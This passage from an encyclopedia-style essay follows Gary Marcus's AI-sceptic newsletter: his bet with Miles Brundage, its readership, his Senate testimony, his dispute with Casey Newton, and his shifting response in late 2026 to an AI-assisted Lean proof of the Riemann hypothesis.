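- make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, again with little or no help

These additions made the bet much easier for Marcus to win. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance. The same page showed a 96% chance that before 2030 AI would manage at least three of the five tasks in his original offer to Musk.

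The bet is still open. A panel of judges will decide it and may take months, so any tally before then is informal. *2025 in AI predictions* credited AI with perhaps one task by the end of 2025, the novel. AI can probably now do the proofs task too, given how much computer-checked mathematics it produced in 2026, but the formal test is strict. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, he and Davis limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, but a system must convert all 20 papers, which come from different fields. The mathematical results of late 2026 also give Brundage a serious case on discoveries, if the judges count mathematics as science.

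The video-game task looks further off. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, but it took about 112,000 steps, and the game is decades old. AI systems now write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but "bug-free" is a standard few human programmers meet. The judges could also fail the obituaries or the legal briefs over a single fabrication. Brundage can still win if AI fails two tasks, but if those are the books and the screenplays, AI has to do everything else on the list by the end of 2027.

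## Its readers and its place in Marcus's public career

Marcus's newsletter had more than 123,000 subscribers by 25 November 2026, according to its home page. He gave an earlier figure of 50,000 in an undated line on his profile on the social network Bluesky. He probably wrote the line in 2024 or later, since Bluesky opened to the general public in February 2024 and he was active there by that December, though he may have left it unchanged while the list grew. The readership has probably more than doubled since he wrote it. Marcus does not seem to have published other totals, so it is impossible to tell whether the growth was steady or came in jumps.

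Both totals include free subscribers and people who never read an issue. If the "thousands" of paid subscribers that Reletter reported in June 2026 were fewer than ten thousand, they made up at most about 8% of the November total. Reletter also ranked the newsletter 27th and 29th in Substack's own charts but did not name the charts. Substack ranks newsletters by subject, so these are probably positions among newsletters on technology or a similar topic, not on the whole platform.

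Likes and comments give a rough idea of how many readers are actively involved. The twelve newest posts on the archive page in early November 2026 had between 78 and 466 likes each, typically about 235. Fewer than one subscriber in 250 liked even the most popular post. Most people who read a newsletter never like a post, so likes are a poor measure of how many open the emails. The number of comments varied more, from 17 on a short note about a busy week for the industry to 184 on a post about a scandal that Marcus thought might threaten the world economy.

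Some of the newsletter's readers are journalists, who can pass a post on to far more people than the mailing list reaches. On 10 September 2026 Josh Marshall, editor of the American political site Talking Points Memo, directed his readers to a newsletter post about two recent warnings about AI. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he quoted Marcus's assessment of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the thinking inside two leading laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". Marshall adopted this view almost unchanged.

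### The Senate, the press and the Vatican

Marcus made his best-known public appearance on 16 May 2023, a year after the launch, when he testified about AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee. Sam Altman, who had mocked his "wall" essay the previous spring, testified at the same hearing. Marcus had already worked out part of his position in the newsletter. In late March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in a post called *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he explained that his main short-term worry was the wide use of mediocre, unreliable AI rather than superintelligence.

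At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked him for his three most important suggestions for legislation. By Marcus's later account, the first was "preflight checks", a review before release like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. This fits the worry in the March post, because a regulator can test whether a product is unreliable before millions of people use it, but would find it much harder to design a test for a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

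Marcus has since used the hearing in his newsletter both as a credential and as a standard for judging later policy. In December 2024 he complained that a critic had left his testimony out of a description of him. In mid-2026 he retold the story of Kennedy's question in a "breaking" post titled *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, which Reletter excerpted.

His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) took the case for regulation to a wider public and urged readers to press for it. He wrote more about AI's limits in The New York Times, which published his essay *The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking* on 3 September 2025 and another in October.

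By 2026, broadcasters were asking Marcus to comment on the day's political news. On 29 September, technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, and Trump said that the United States must not lose its lead over China. Geoff Bennett interviewed Marcus about the meeting that evening for PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Marcus had taken the same position in the Senate, where he asked for checks by someone outside the companies.

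In May or June 2026 Marcus published *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, a response to a new interview with Hinton, the neural-network pioneer. On 31 October he announced in *Report from the Vatican* that he had met Pope Leo XIV the day before, which he called a "singular honor". Nothing shows that the earlier post led to the invitation. The report received 466 likes, the most of the twelve posts on the archive page.

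Marcus has also used the newsletter to campaign. Earlier in 2026 he ended a post with the hashtag #deleteChatGPT, aimed at a single company. On 9 September he called for a broader boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code, so the title covers most of the industry's best-known products but not AI as a whole, a distinction Marcus has long insisted on. In 2024 he wrote that he used speech recognition, satellite navigation and web search almost every day but hardly ever felt the need for an LLM. A boycott would therefore inconvenience him less than it would a programmer. Calling for one also makes him harder to treat as a neutral forecaster, because he is now asking readers to help bring about the decline he has been predicting.

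### The dispute with Casey Newton

The main argument over Marcus's standing as a commentator took place in December 2024, when Casey Newton published an essay on what he called the "phony comforts" of AI scepticism. Newton writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, and was then best known for the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. He wrote that it was fun to say that AI was fake and useless, but the evidence was mounting that it was real and dangerous. He associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that LLMs would go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed.

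Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He said Newton had emailed him in the afternoon, received notes and posted the essay two hours later. In one of those notes, Marcus had told Newton that AGI would come but the field would need new ideas first. Marcus also denied ever saying that LLMs would disappear. He expected them to survive as one tool among several in hybrid systems, even if the companies selling them lost much of their value.

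Marcus was right that "not soon" and "perhaps never" are different forecasts, and he had told Newton in writing which one he held. He also answered the contrast between "fake" and "dangerous" well. A system that is unreliable on facts can still produce propaganda, and one that makes things up becomes more dangerous if an army uses it to choose targets. He cited OpenAI's newly announced partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker.

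Marcus agreed with more of Newton's essay than his own title suggests. Newton had written that AI needed its own regulator, which Marcus also wanted. Marcus said he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs but would not "bet the entire species" on it. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing, since a global treaty might take ten years to negotiate.

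Newton's second argument is harder to dismiss. He conceded that Marcus did not exactly say that AI was fake, but thought his arguments were "extremely useful" to people who did, because they supplied academic credentials and an appearance of rigour. Marcus compared this to saying that Taylor Swift does not endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music. The comparison doesn't quite work, because many of Marcus's readers presumably subscribe in order to decide what to think about AI, whereas Swift's listeners don't rely on her for their views on murder. Newton's claim was about the effect of the writing, so stating accurately what Marcus believes does not settle it.

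Marshall's use of the newsletter in 2026 is a small piece of evidence on Marcus's side, because Marcus's scepticism made the danger more credible to at least one influential reader. Marshall had noticed left-leaning critics of AI dismissing Coxon's warning as another attempt by the industry to frighten people. He thought they dismissed it too easily, and he used Marcus's remarks to argue that the warning deserved attention.

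Marcus also objected to being made to represent a whole movement. He named fifteen other critics of LLMs, among them Emily Bender, Melanie Mitchell and his co-authors Ernest Davis and Sasha Luccioni, and said Newton had mentioned none of them. He accused Scott Alexander of using the same trick in 2022. Several people on Bluesky took Marcus's side, including the journalist Ed Zitron, who called the rhetoric in Newton's essay "disgraceful". Newton returned to the subject in *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, a Platformer article that presented responses from Marcus and many others.

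The reply has dated badly on mathematics. Repeating a complaint from his exchange with Alexander, Marcus said that Newton confused fixing an example with fixing a type of error. He maintained that none of the weaknesses he and Davis had found in GPT-3, mathematical reasoning among them, had been "remotely robustly solved". But by the autumn of 2026 AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics, whose solutions a model could not have memorised.

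### The Riemann hypothesis

Marcus had begun to respond to those results in October, when he published *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* the day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics manuscripts. He warned that he had written it "in extreme haste" before a long flight. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method and had not explained how the model was designed or trained, how often it failed, or whether it wrote each proof in one attempt. Without this information, he argued, nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of a subject in which computers can check the answers. He gave the second part of the post to the mathematician Terence Tao.

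A bigger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

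The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, sets out what they had to establish, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
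- Does it prove the theorem it states?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking?

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the checkers did not have to trust Alpöge's wording of it.

In his newsletter post of 22 November, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus accepted the result and called it "truly, genuinely amazing", but he wanted to correct the impression that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have managed without him. The proof also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalized over several years. Marcus pointed out that medicine and business have no comparable library, and that correctness is much harder to verify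 in those fields. He compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat that did not carry over to much else.

Alpöge did play a real part. Torres notes that Quanta Magazine also contrasted his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which had needed a single prompt. But that contrast weakens Marcus's broader point, because it shows how much AI was already doing in mathematics with very little help. On 23 November, the day after Marcus's post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, which settles an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The same day, three computer scientists posted a faster method for a classic network problem and said that AI had generated all its main ideas. Marcus had better grounds for doubting that success with checkable proofs would transfer to work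 that no program can check.

Marcus was too quick to play down the mathematics. He wrote that, so far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. But according to Torres, two number theorists had already discussed in Scientific American what its new ideas might lead to.

Marcus behaved much worse on X (formerly Twitter). On the day of the announcement, a commentator there claimed to have found a possibly fatal flaw in the proof. On 23 November, two days after the Lean and Mathlib statement, she said she had deciphered the code and that it did not prove the hypothesis. Marcus took her side and helped spread her claims, according to the journalist Jesse Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026). He also reportedly demanded apologies from AI researchers and blamed sexism for the hostility towards her.

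Her refutation was false. Mathematicians replied that the supposed errors were harmless tautologies, statements that are true whatever the facts. A library of 17 million lines can contain any number of these. They may be pointless, but they can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the whole chain of reasoning behind the final result. A tautology would matter only if it were hidden in the statement of the theorem itself, which Buzzard's first question is meant to catch.

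It was a strange claim for Marcus to support. He had argued for years that AI needed symbolic tools whose output could be verified, and in the newsletter he had just given Lean much of the credit for the proof. Accepting the refutation meant trusting one person's reading of the code over that kind of verification.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), a blog post about the VP and VNP proofs, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that people would seize on unused Lean code, or on small differences between the code and the written version, to declare such proofs wrong. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he quoted a friend's remark that crackpot "solutions" to famous problems had given way to crackpot "refutations". He was attacking a general habit in these passages, but he reportedly also accused Marcus by name of passing a "crackpot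 claim" to his followers.

Singal criticized Marcus more directly, faulting him for not making basic checks on his source. He thought the people who amplified the original claim were a bigger problem than the claim itself. Singal uses Claude every day and has little patience with people who think recent progress in AI is hype, although he takes no position on whether the industry is in a financial bubble. His criticism doesn't depend on these views, because Marcus could have read the public Lean and Mathlib statement before he posted.

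The episode gives some support to Newton's second argument. People were eager to hear that the proof was a sham, and Marcus, a well-known academic, publicly supported that claim even though he had accepted the proof in his own newsletter. Subscribers who did not follow him on X may have seen only the more careful account in the newsletter. It is unclear whether Marcus has since withdrawn his support for the refutation or answered Aaronson and Singal.
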